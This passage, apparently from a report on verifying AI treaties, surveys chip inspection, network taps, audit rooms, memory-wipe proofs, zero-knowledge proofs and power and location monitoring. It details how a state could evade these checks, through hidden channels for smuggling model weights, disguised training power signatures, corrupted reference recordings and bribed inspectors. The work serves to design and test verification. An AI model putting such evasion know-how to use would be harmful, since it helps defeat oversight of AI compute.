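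Designers can avoid these pairs by excluding the cell types involved. When Dorschel and colleagues excluded all nine from the 28-nanometre design, the circuit's area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. This remedy assumes that the designer is honest and that the attacker only exchanges standard cells. Detecting altered dopants would need more sensitive imaging, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to be costly and difficult across a whole chip.

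False alarms also limit how large a chip inspectors can check. Puschner and colleagues had about one false alarm per 3,000 cells. At that rate, a security module with 100,000 cells would produce about 33, few enough for analysts to examine individually. If an H100's 80 billion transistors formed cells of ten transistors each, the whole chip would produce about 2.7 million. The true number could be much lower, since a large part of the chip is repetitive memory, but the difference is large enough to favour checking only a small module.

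Scanning destroys the chip, so inspectors can check only a sample. X-rays can produce detailed images of an intact chip, but so far this has required a particle accelerator. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows less detail. If every chip contains the trojan, one good scan may be enough. If only 1% do, inspectors would need to scan about 300 chips, by the sampling formula from earlier. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $9 million, not including laboratory work.

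The work may also be slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by stripping many copies at once, each down to a different layer. That works well if all copies are identical, but if only 1% contain a trojan that is visible on one layer, inspectors would need about 300 copies for each of the 100 layers, or 30,000 chips worth $900 million. Scanning only the security module would be much cheaper, but would miss a trojan elsewhere that feeds the module false data.

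A scan can also reveal a false specification. If a designer understates a chip's speed, a verifier who adds up the declared work will miss some spare capacity. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with known ones for a rough check, or working out the true speed from the scanned circuit and its clock.

### Watching the factory

If the parties oversaw manufacturing jointly, they would rely less on scans. Observers from both sides could confirm that the factory received the agreed design files, follow the chips through production, and choose the samples themselves. Dorschel and colleagues recommend authenticated file transfers, strict access controls and a record of every change, because these measures reduce the opportunities for tampering.

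Overseeing production could work even for a chip too complex to scan completely. But the observers would have to understand a process that the manufacturer keeps secret, and they might still miss a small change by a bribed employee. They would also have to guard the chips through packaging and delivery, or someone could replace them after the inspection. Overseeing production also wouldn't catch a trojan that was already in the design.

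### Is a mutually trusted processor worth pursuing?

Petrie and colleagues are more hopeful about these remedies than most. They want flexHEG devices to be fully open source and auditable, with a supply chain that all relevant parties can monitor to their satisfaction. They are confident that some version of the proposal is technically feasible.

Cankaya advises researchers to give very low priority to general-purpose processors or AI chips that two rival states could both trust. The most capable states are inventive attackers, and there is no accepted way to prove that a complex circuit contains nothing hidden. Even a trustworthy processor would need other complex parts around it, such as the chips that convert light from a fibre-optic cable into data. Securing such parts well enough to satisfy even one government takes years. Cankaya would rather let each side use devices it trusts to check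 the other side's devices, so they don't need a shared chip.

Experience in nuclear arms control supports Cankaya's caution. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reported that thirty years of research had produced no warhead-confirmation device that both hosts and inspectors would trust, and proposed going back to a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors. Baker (2023) was more optimistic about AI treaties, provided that states first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect hardware.

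An H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as that old processor, so Cankaya's advice seems right for whole AI chips. It is less clearly right for a small module that only stores keys and signs statements, since both sides could study an open design, prove some of its properties and scan samples. A flexHEG needs more than such a module, because its checking processor has to handle everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. Ansari notes that the published designs do not address how much this would slow the chip down, and that the processor would be a single point of failure. A faster and more versatile processor will also be harder for two rivals to inspect.

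## Can verification work without chips that both sides trust?

If two rivals cannot trust the same chip, each can bring its own and they can compare the results. Cankaya has drafted a design based on this idea for monitoring a data centre without changing its AI chips. Both sides still have to inspect and trust some physical parts, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but none of these contains computing circuits.

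As in the scheme described earlier, network taps hash the traffic, and the verifier later challenges a random sample of the hashes. The prover submits the original data to an isolated audit room inside the data centre, where each side's own machines repeat the computation and compare the result with the record. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

### One request, from prompt to audit

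Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The chatbot runs on a pod, a group of a few hundred AI chips that exchange data freely with each other but can reach the outside world only through a tapped link.

1. The request passes the tap on its way in, and the answer passes it on the way out. To the tap, both are part of one stream of bytes that also contains file transfers, maintenance commands and other customers' traffic.
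2. The tap hashes the stream a few packets at a time without interpreting it. It adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each side notes for itself when a hash arrives.
3. The hashes travel to the verifier over an optical fibre that also delivers a copy to the prover. The prover recomputes them from its own record of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
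4. The prover stores the original data and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. Weeks later, the verifier happens to choose hashes that cover this request. Its challenge enters the audit room over a one-way link.
6. The prover submits the original data, along with the details needed to repeat the computation, such as the model's weights and the software versions.
7. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. The prover trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then runs the model on the contract again. It also checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the answer served a forbidden purpose.
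8. If the clusters agree, a short verdict goes to both sides. When nothing is wrong, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about.

The prover fails the check outright if a record is missing or does not match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment faulty, so the parties investigate. If the clusters disagree, no verdict leaves the room and the parties also investigate. A dishonest verifier could make its cluster fail on purpose to learn about the data, since each failure can reveal one bit. The parties would need to agree in advance how many failures to tolerate.

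As long as the prover keeps the records, the verifier can examine them later with newer software. A cheater would then need a disguise that future software also can't detect.

### How each side checks the other's machines

The verifier relies on the tap, but the tap handles the prover's secrets, so the prover needs to see everything the tap sends. The prover can do this with a passive optical splitter, two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. The splitter has no software, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope.

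A copy of the data may not be enough, because a malicious tap could hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. Cankaya would have the prover relay the hashes through its own equipment, which converts the light to an electrical signal and back to light at times the prover chooses. The prover could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relayed signal to the verifier's device for comparison.

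The one-way link into the audit room is equally simple. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. Splitters along the fibre let the prover check that no light travels backwards.

Repeating a large model's computation takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya would put each fast machine, the executor, under the control of a much simpler one, the instructor. The instructor gives the executor the inputs but withholds the prover's claimed answer, so that a compromised executor can't copy it and can reliably produce a match only by running the computation correctly. The instructor then compares the two answers, which is simple enough that engineers can mathematically verify the circuits that do it.

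A research system called TrustGuard is a partial precedent for this. In it, a small device repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The prototype needed only 3,543 lines of circuit description. Withholding the answer from the executor works only if the executor cannot get it another way, for instance from a cue that the prover hides in the submitted data.

A cheating prover controls its own cluster, so it has to defeat the verifier's cluster and the third party's in the same way at the same time. That is difficult only if the clusters differ in hardware and software. If they all run the same flawed program, one attack could defeat them together.

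### The gateway for a whole data centre

Cankaya and colleagues worked out the tap in more detail in June 2026. Their Secure Gateway Device sits where a data centre's network connects to the outside world, and it both hashes the traffic and removes hidden messages from it.

Every network packet has header fields that the sender can set fairly freely. A customer who sends 1,000 requests a second and chooses between two port numbers each time can smuggle about 10 megabytes a day into the data centre. The gateway overwrites such fields with random numbers. If one side supplied those numbers, it could hide its own messages in them, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a secret number, then both reveal their numbers and the gateway combines them. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries little information.

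The data rates look manageable. The team assumed 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, and a wasteful format that wraps every token in 200 bytes of text. This would produce 40 gigabytes, or 320 gigabits, of outgoing traffic a second. Twelve hashing circuits on a programmable chip that costs about $4,000 could process 410 gigabits a second. Storing a year of this traffic would take 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

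Hashing very short messages could expose the prover's secrets. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, the verifier could hash each of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens per message, or covering about a hundred packets with each hash.

The team has not built a hardware prototype, only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second, or about 1/8,000 of what the data centre in the example would need. The individual parts are better proven. Other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to capture and timestamp its network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team would need a few months to build a demonstration device.

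### What can still get out

The gateway is meant to keep the results of a secret computation from leaving, but it does not stop the computation from running. Its success depends on how much data a cheater can still hide in permitted traffic.

The prover can smuggle out the most information through the AI's output. Because of rounding differences, a repeated computation may not give exactly the same words. If the verifier tolerates small deviations, the prover can encode a secret message by choosing among the tolerated words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the prover can hide about 0.1 bits per token this way, compared with up to 17 bits if nobody repeats the computation. The table applies their figures to a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity and a prover that controls every answer. It also includes the limit of roughly a kilobit a second that Cankaya considers realistic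 for signals that bypass the network.

| Hidden channel | Capacity | Time to smuggle out a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| AI output that nobody re-runs | 6.8 gigabits a second | 20 minutes |
| AI output, if re-runs tolerate rounding differences | 40 megabits a second | Under 3 days |
| Radio, sound and power lines | 1 kilobit a second | 250 years |
| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit a day | 20 million years |

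Exact re-runs would close the channel that could carry a whole model, but they would do much less to stop short results from getting out. At a kilobit a second, it takes eight seconds to send 1,000 characters, enough for a password or the outline of a military plan. The design also doesn't limit hidden data coming in, since customers can type whatever they like.

### Wiping the memory

A secretly trained model could also stay inside the data centre until the state found a use for it. One remedy is to periodically erase the servers' memory and reload only approved files. The verifier needs proof of the erasure, because the state could pretend to wipe a disk and keep the model.

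The engineering firm Amodo Design has run first tests of such a proof, which samdorey describes in *Memory Wipes*. The prover fills the whole memory with values called labels, then has to read back labels from random locations within a short time limit. If it kept a secret model in part of the memory, it has no room for some of the labels and must recompute them on demand. The labels depend on each other to make this slow. The label L(n) for location n is

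L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ)),

where H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which n depends, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. Computing one label therefore requires computing others first.

The proof is secure if a cheater cannot recompute a missing label before the time limit expires. Amodo's test processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 within a one-millisecond limit. The team arranged the labels so that recomputing any label it might request would take at least 65,536 hashes. A state with faster hashing hardware than the verifier assumed might still recompute a label in time.

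Labels that are hard to recompute are also slow to produce. Filling 130 gibibytes with one large structure of labels would take 61 hours, because the processor would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many labels as it stored. Dividing the memory into many small structures made this much faster. The team estimated from tests on Nvidia H200 chips that filling one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

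With disks, the estimate rises to about 24 hours. This is also an extrapolation, from a single one-terabyte disk that took an hour and 35 minutes to fill, to a GB200 tray with 15 times as much storage. The disk averaged about 160 megabytes a second, although it was advertised at 4,000. Writing to several disks at once might shorten the time. A weekly wipe would take up 14% of the servers' time if it lasted 24 hours, compared with 0.4% if it lasted 43 minutes.

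A commentator on these results calculated that a full wipe would leave more than 100 terabytes per rack unwiped, though Amodo did not measure this. The calculation counts spare flash memory inside the disks, which a computer normally cannot address but an owner might reach by reprogramming the disk's controller. samdorey expects less than one gibibyte to escape the wipe if the servers run a minimal operating system, but that figure appears to leave out the spare flash memory, which a verifier facing a state could not ignore. Keeping disks out of the pods would avoid both the delay and the problem of spare memory, but the disks would then need monitoring wherever they were.

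All connected devices also have to be full at the same time, or the prover could move its secret model between them during the wipe. Network switches have memory too, and the team has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

The audit room is an attractive target because it brings the prover's secrets together with complex machines that the verifier controls. Cankaya would replace it with zero-knowledge proofs if they became efficient enough. These let the prover show that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. In this case, the prover shows that it knows some w for which C(x, w) = y, where C is the model's computation, x the prompt, y the answer, and w the secret weights and intermediate results. The verifier checks the proof with its own software and doesn't need to trust the machine that produced it.

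These proofs take far more computing power than the work they describe. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which needed 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. One chip could make about 108 proofs a day. That rate is still useful if answers are sampled at random. In a data centre with 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof were valid, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the answers were false. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya estimates that the same assurance would take 1,000 chips.

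Proofs have since become faster to generate. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given response. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reports that one Nvidia H100 can generate proofs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, at 110 tokens a second. At that speed, one chip could prove about 4,600 answers of 2,048 tokens a day, more than 40 times as many as with zkLLM. This comparison is rough because the two results involve different chips and models.

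Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) that the overhead of proving an answer is 70 to 95 times the computation needed to run the model. Proving every answer would therefore be impractical for most services. Proving one in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the total computation, which is within the range that Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept.

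Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. But a proof covers only the computation it describes. A state could produce a valid proof for every answer its chatbot gave and still use the same chips for secret training between requests. The parties would still need taps and wipes, or a full account of the chips' time, to show that nothing else ran. A proof also doesn't establish that the model is safe or that the answer had a lawful purpose, unless the parties can express those requirements as part of the computation.

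Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round fractions, so the proved computation can differ slightly from the real one and leave room for hidden messages. According to Cankaya, reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. Standard proof systems also hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture, which companies may regard as a trade secret. Finally, errors in proof software have allowed people to prove false statements, so both sides would have to examine that software closely.

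### How far the claim holds

Cankaya claims that no digital device needs both sides' trust. The cross-checks support this in principle, though nobody has yet tested the complete system against skilled attackers. But the design largely moves the need for trust from the chips to the building, the cables and the count of chips elsewhere.

The building matters because the taps are useful only if all traffic passes through them, and one hidden cable would make every hash irrelevant. Servers can also send signals by radio, sound or their power supply, so Cankaya proposes jammers, filters and sensors to weaken those signals. Filters that meet existing security standards are mostly made by hand in small numbers, and a treaty would need them in bulk. The draft assumes correct installation and does not settle how to power the taps. The proposal also depends on guards and inspectors, whom a state might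 bribe or threaten.

The audit room needs stricter isolation than the servers. A leak of a few bits a second from the servers is tolerable, because leaking a whole model at that rate would take centuries. In the audit room, the verifier's programmable machines process the prover's secrets, and a few well-chosen bits could reveal something valuable. The room may be as small as three server racks, so it is practical to guard closely at one site, though doing so at hundreds of sites would be harder.

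Critics of the draft have pointed out that both sides would at least have to trust the same system for tracking chips, because taps reveal nothing about secret data centres. Cankaya agrees that this is a very important problem but leaves it outside the design, and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

Another objection, raised by one critic, is that exact re-runs would require every part of the software to behave identically each time, so a single update could break the system. This would burden honest work too, and might drive it to unmonitored hardware. Cankaya replied that most software for running finished models already gives identical results under fixed conditions. To repeat a computation, the audit room needs a record of the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together.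 Only the last changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step. Cankaya has demonstrated exact repetition with a small model. Cankaya and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's output exactly repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. The critic conceded the point for finished models, but not for training.

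Training is harder to monitor for two reasons. Each step starts from the state that the earlier steps produced, so repeating a step requires a stored copy of that state, which can take up terabytes for a large model. The chips also exchange huge amounts of data throughout the run, so either the monitored boundary has to enclose the whole cluster or taps have to sample the very fast cables inside it. Amodo Design is still studying whether passive splitters work reliably at those speeds.

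If a training run spans several data centres, the fast links between them need monitoring too. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, and expects larger data centres to make such runs unnecessary. Harack and colleagues instead assumed that developers will learn to spread training over many small sites. If they are right, the design would routinely have to handle multi-site runs.

Cankaya would start by verifying the use of finished models, and rely on audits of newly trained models until training itself can be verified. That would already make large secret training runs difficult on chips declared for other work. A pod of 300 chips would need about 130 years to finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations by itself, and pods working together would have to send traffic through the taps, which inspectors could not match to any declared job. Cheating would be much easier on a declared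 training cluster, because its chips already have the fast connections that a forbidden run would need. An audit of the finished model might not reveal that the same cluster had also trained another one.

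## Can sensor readings and location reports be faked?

A second, secret training run on a declared cluster would leave physical traces even if no software recorded it. The chips would draw current in a recognisable pattern, which a verifier could measure with a sensor on the power cable. If the state moved some of the chips to a hidden site instead, their replies to the verifier's servers might take too long to arrive. To fake this evidence, the state would have to falsify physical measurements as well as software records.

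### What current reveals

Switching a transistor takes a little energy, so the current a chip draws rises and falls with its work. In each training step, the model processes some data, and the chip calculates how each weight should change and then updates the weights. The update mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so the arithmetic circuits are less active and the current briefly dips. A finished model answering questions never updates its weights, so it does not produce this dip. When thousands of chips train one model together, they also all pause about once a second to exchange results, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls with them.

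For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A program trained on these samples distinguished between training, the use of finished models, and other work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on.

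Chips also have built-in sensors. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recognised training from these sensors' readings with 98.2% accuracy in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But the operator's software reads the sensors, so a state could replay old readings from permitted work while the chip trained a forbidden model. A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids this problem.

### A detector that learns only permitted work

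Both of these programs learned to recognise training, so they might miss training that is disguised in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson tested the opposite approach, in which the operator declares everything the chip will do and the verifier records the current during that work. A program then learns to recognise the declared work from these recordings, and anything else is treated as suspicious.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200 GPU. The permitted work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A program divided the recordings into five-second windows and scored how much each one differed from permitted work. Kimpson used separate recordings of permitted work to set a threshold, and the program flagged every window above it. The test included ordinary training and five disguised versions, which mixed training with permitted work or changed the training's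 timing or power use. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with prohibited training, although Kimpson had given it no examples of training or of the disguises.

Kimpson also ran the program as a continuous monitor that raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. The test day included 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, the shortest lasting about five seconds. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. Its only alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work was the false alarm discussed earlier.

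These results come from one chip and one small model with 168 million parameters, and all 188 episodes used the same kind of disguise. The margin was also thin, so a slightly better disguise might have passed. Permitted work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while hidden training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71.

### Corrupting the reference

The weak point of this method is the reference, the set of recordings that defines permitted work, because the state controls the chip while the verifier makes those recordings.

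Some faults in the reference are obvious. When Kimpson included only the generation of answers in it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, so a verifier would soon notice that something was wrong. But if the reference includes secret training, the monitor raises no alarm when hidden training takes place.

Kimpson set the threshold so that 5% of the windows in the threshold recordings scored above it. If about 5% of those windows contain training, the threshold rises to the level of training's scores. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 of permitted work, or a minute and a half of training in about half an hour, detection of the hardest disguise fell to zero. The monitor also flagged less permitted work than before, so a verifier might have thought it was working better.

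The recordings the program learns from can also be corrupted if they include AI training. When training made up 7% of them, the program accepted a full fine-tuning run as normal. An honest mistake can be just as damaging. In another test, the program learned only from recordings of the AI generating answers, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idle time. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

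The absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence that a state is complying. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and regularly run some real training to check that the monitor flags it. The test training has to be disguised in ways a state might use. After the 18 added windows made the monitor miss training with the hardest disguise, it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so a test with ordinary training would have given false reassurance.

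Witnessing the recordings is difficult because the verifier has to know that the chip is not training at the time, which is what the monitor is supposed to establish. Inspectors might need to control the chip's software during the recording. Baker and colleagues would instead record permitted work on the verifier's own chips. This gives the state one less chance to corrupt the reference, but the recordings then have to match the behaviour of different chips. Even on a single chip, a reference recorded in one session flagged 29% of the same permitted work when it was run on other days.

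### Beyond the tested disguises

Kimpson assumed that the operator controls the software but cannot touch the probe and does not adapt the disguises to the detector. A state could tamper with the probe. It could also adapt its disguises by buying the same chip and probe and practising until its hidden training scored below the threshold.

New disguises seem to be a serious danger. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four, each time with a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48–88% under the fourth, which Kimpson did not test. An extra rule that looked for the dip in current raised the detection rate for the fourth disguise to at least 98%, but the researchers designed that rule for a disguise they already knew. The four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

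A state could also change what reaches the sensor by tampering with the probe or supplying power along a route the probe does not cover. Kimpson's probe already misses the current the chip draws through its slot in the server. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the power fluctuations that training produces.

In simulations for *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a meter that took two readings a second detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise tested concealed training in 73% of five-minute checks, but only 13% of runs escaped detection for a whole day. With this disguise, a small test model needed 93% more computing to learn equally well. If the same held at full scale, an example run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips would take 280 days instead of 145,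 leaving other states more time to respond. The paper also discusses batteries as an untested threat to a meter that covers a whole building.

Batteries would cost money but would not slow the training. The team suggests putting a second meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries, because the batteries would have to charge and discharge in time with the training. Nobody has yet tried any of this in a real data centre.

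### How much computation does a power reading allow?

If a data centre may train small models, recognising training does not settle whether the state trained a larger one. The verifier has to know how much computation took place, and energy use is a poor guide to that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, write the total as

energy = (r₁ × declared operations) + (r₂ × hidden operations) + overhead,

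where r₁ and r₂ are the energy that each kind of operation uses. The meter shows only the total. On an Nvidia A100 chip, r₁ ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for one number format, mainly because some data take more energy to process than others. A hidden operation could cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. A state could therefore run its declared work at the low cost, let the verifier assume the high one, and use the difference for about two hidden operations per declared operation, if the chip had time for them.

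In an experiment, the team hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity in this way. They calculated an upper limit of 116%, which is above 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. The limit falls to 5.9% if the verifier can re-run the declared work, knows the chip's clock speed, and can assume the hidden work is a realistic AI computation on a chip that is already warm. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use, and re-running the work helps very little if the verifier does not know the clock speed.

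As a rough illustration, 41% of the peak capacity of 100,000 H100s could finish the example run in about 140 days, while 5.9% would take 2.7 years. The first figure overstates the danger because the hidden operations used a number format poorly suited to training a leading model. Still, the difference suggests that a power meter is much more useful alongside other checks than by itself.

### Timing a chip's reply

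A location check relies on the speed of light. The verifier's server, whose position is known, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the server measures the total time, t. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the responder's distance is at most

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. A round trip of 2 milliseconds therefore puts the responder within 300 km. A state can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but it cannot make the chip seem nearer, because a chip 1,000 km from the server needs at least 6.7 milliseconds however good its connection is. This holds only if the number is unpredictable. Otherwise, the chip could send its reply before the challenge arrived.

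Real replies are slower than this limit. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip takes time to sign its reply. An honest chip 200 km away would need at least 2 milliseconds over fibre, so the verifier could only place it within 300 km. Each further millisecond of delay adds 150 km to that radius. O'Gara and colleagues describe using several servers, each of which defines a circle, so that the chip must be where all the circles overlap. But Scher and Thiergart rate the method's precision as relatively low.

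*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the policy research institute IAPS, also finds that timing-based location is much less precise than satellite positioning (GPS) but harder to fake. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from the signals it picks up, so its owner could feed it false signals or alter the result.

However, the timing method locates whoever holds the device key, which need not be the chip if the state has extracted the key.

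### Smugglers and states

Most work on location checks is about smuggling. In October 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of how such checks could help the United States enforce its chip export controls. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the study, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and timed replies met its requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every one. But Feldgoise acknowledged that timed replies have serious limitations and recommended physical inspections as a supplement.

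These checks are meant to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, which they can do even if some smugglers evade them.

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the software could indicate which country a chip is in, but that Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner describes Nvidia's location monitoring as optional for customers, so a smuggler could decline to use it.

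The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), manufacturers could probably add timed replies with a firmware update, which would extend coverage to many existing chips. The US semiconductor industry association has called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia privately told him that it could meet them.

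Even if the method works well against smugglers, a state could defeat it in ways that most smugglers cannot.

| What the check needs | Smuggler | State under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A secret device key | Extracting a key from every chip would reduce the profit | Can pay for a laboratory and attack thousands of chips |
| A location precise enough to reveal the violation | Has to take the chips to another country | Can hide the chips elsewhere in its own country |
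| A server with an accurate clock | Rarely has access to the server | May control the land, cables and power supply around it |
| A chip that replies | Silence gives investigators a lead | Can blame a fault, or use chips that it never declared |

Precision is a problem even if every key stays secret. A circle with a radius of 300 km covers more area than the United Kingdom. Locating a chip to within such a circle may be enough to show that it has not left Singapore for China, but both parties to a US–Chinese treaty would legally have thousands of chips in their own territory. If China moved some of its chips from a declared data centre to a secret one 50 km away, the chips might well stay inside the same circle.

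A server beside the data centre could locate the chip more precisely, since a reply within 0.1 milliseconds would put it no more than 15 km away. But the verifier would have to protect that server on the other state's territory. The chip would also have to sign its reply very quickly, because a delay of only 0.1 milliseconds would double that distance.

### Making both kinds of evidence harder to fake

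Unpredictable challenges can help detect faked sensor readings as well as faked locations. Inspectors could order a chip, without warning, to perform a random sequence of tasks and check that the measured current changes to match. A recording of earlier readings would fail this test. The tests would have to be frequent, however, because a state might replay a recording between tests and switch to real readings as soon as one began.

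The verifier also needs to control its instruments. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an external probe would require access to the hardware and probably continuous monitoring on site. Secrecy can help too. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips, so smugglers cannot know which shipments are safe to divert. Treaty inspectors could not easily hide devices, because the host state would want to examine whatever they brought in.

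Independent measurements can expose a falsified sensor reading. The electricity leaving a substation must equal what its customers use, apart from small losses, so a falsified customer meter creates a gap between the substation's reading and the total from customers' meters. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) proposes using such gaps to find undeclared clusters. Even a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts with cooling, about as much as 20 American homes. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar comparisons to find electricity theft by cannabis growers and cut the thefts by more than 80%.

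A state that controls its electricity companies could falsify the readings at every level. A state could also generate its own power. Parshall leaves this possibility aside, while *How to Catch a GPU* describes it as a fairly simple way to avoid detection.

Power readings can also test location reports. By Parshall's figures, 10,000 busy H100s should draw about 16 megawatts with cooling. If location reports place 10,000 chips in a data centre that draws only 8 megawatts, about half of them are either idle or somewhere else. The state could make up the missing 8 megawatts with electric heaters, but it would have to hide the heaters from inspectors.

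Inspectors who visit a site can find heaters, batteries, extra cables and damaged probes that remote measurements miss. They can also check whether a random sample of the registered chips is in the building. The visit has to come as a surprise, or the state could bring the chips back in time. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the US bill for calling for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice.

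## What if insiders help the cheating state?

A surprise inspection fails if someone warns the data centre that inspectors are coming. Technicians, chip designers, guards and the inspectors themselves could all help a state cheat. But the state also needs people to carry out the violation, and any of them could report it to the verifier.

### Insiders who help the cheater

The staff of a declared data centre already work for the cheating side, so the state does not need to bribe them. It could order a technician to fit a hidden cable during a repair, or to blame tampering damage on a hardware fault. The state could also move the work away from inspectors. Wasil and colleagues warn that a developer might conceal its code, or finish a project in an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

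Employees of chip companies can do more damage, because one altered design affects a whole production run. A specialist with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people would normally know about such a change. It would require approvals in company software and sign-off from several layers of staff, and it would leave a paper trail. These controls may stop one corrupt engineer, but they offer little protection if the government orders managers to approve the change. An employee with access to the key that signs firmware is just as dangerous, because many chips may accept firmware signed with the same key.

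The verifier's own staff are also targets. A host state could bribe an inspector, or threaten relatives who live within its reach. The inspector might then overlook a repaired seal, or reveal which records the verifier will examine next. Revealing the sample would do more harm, because 300 random checks can't detect cheating if the host knows which 300 jobs will be checked and cheats only on others.

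### Making corruption harder

Proposals for AI treaties cover corrupt inspectors in much less detail than compromised hardware, although mixed inspection teams are an exception. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, both the accused state and the state that requested an inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The United States and China would also place their own auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Bribing a whole team is harder when its members answer to rival governments. But an accused state that can veto inspectors may reject the most stubborn ones and accept those it hopes to influence.

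A treaty could also adopt the two-person rule that armed forces use for nuclear weapons, under which nobody performs a sensitive task alone. If the host has an independent 10% chance of corrupting each inspector, its chance of corrupting both inspectors in a pair is 1%. The benefit disappears if the host has recruited the official who chooses the pairs.

The same principle applies to signing keys. Cryptography can divide a key among five holders so that at least three must cooperate to use it. If the state has a 10% chance of corrupting each holder, its chance of corrupting at least three is about 0.9%. This assumes that the holders answer to different governments, because a state could order five employees of one company to sign. The arrangement also lets any three holders block a legitimate update by refusing to sign.

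Rotating inspectors between sites gives a host less time to identify and pressure each one. Rotation works if recruiting an inspector takes longer than a posting lasts, and if the verifier has enough trained staff. However, newcomers are less likely to notice that something has changed. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes full-time auditors inside high-risk organisations, modelled on the inspectors the United States has stationed at its nuclear power plants since 1978. These auditors would know the site well, but the host would have more time to pressure them.

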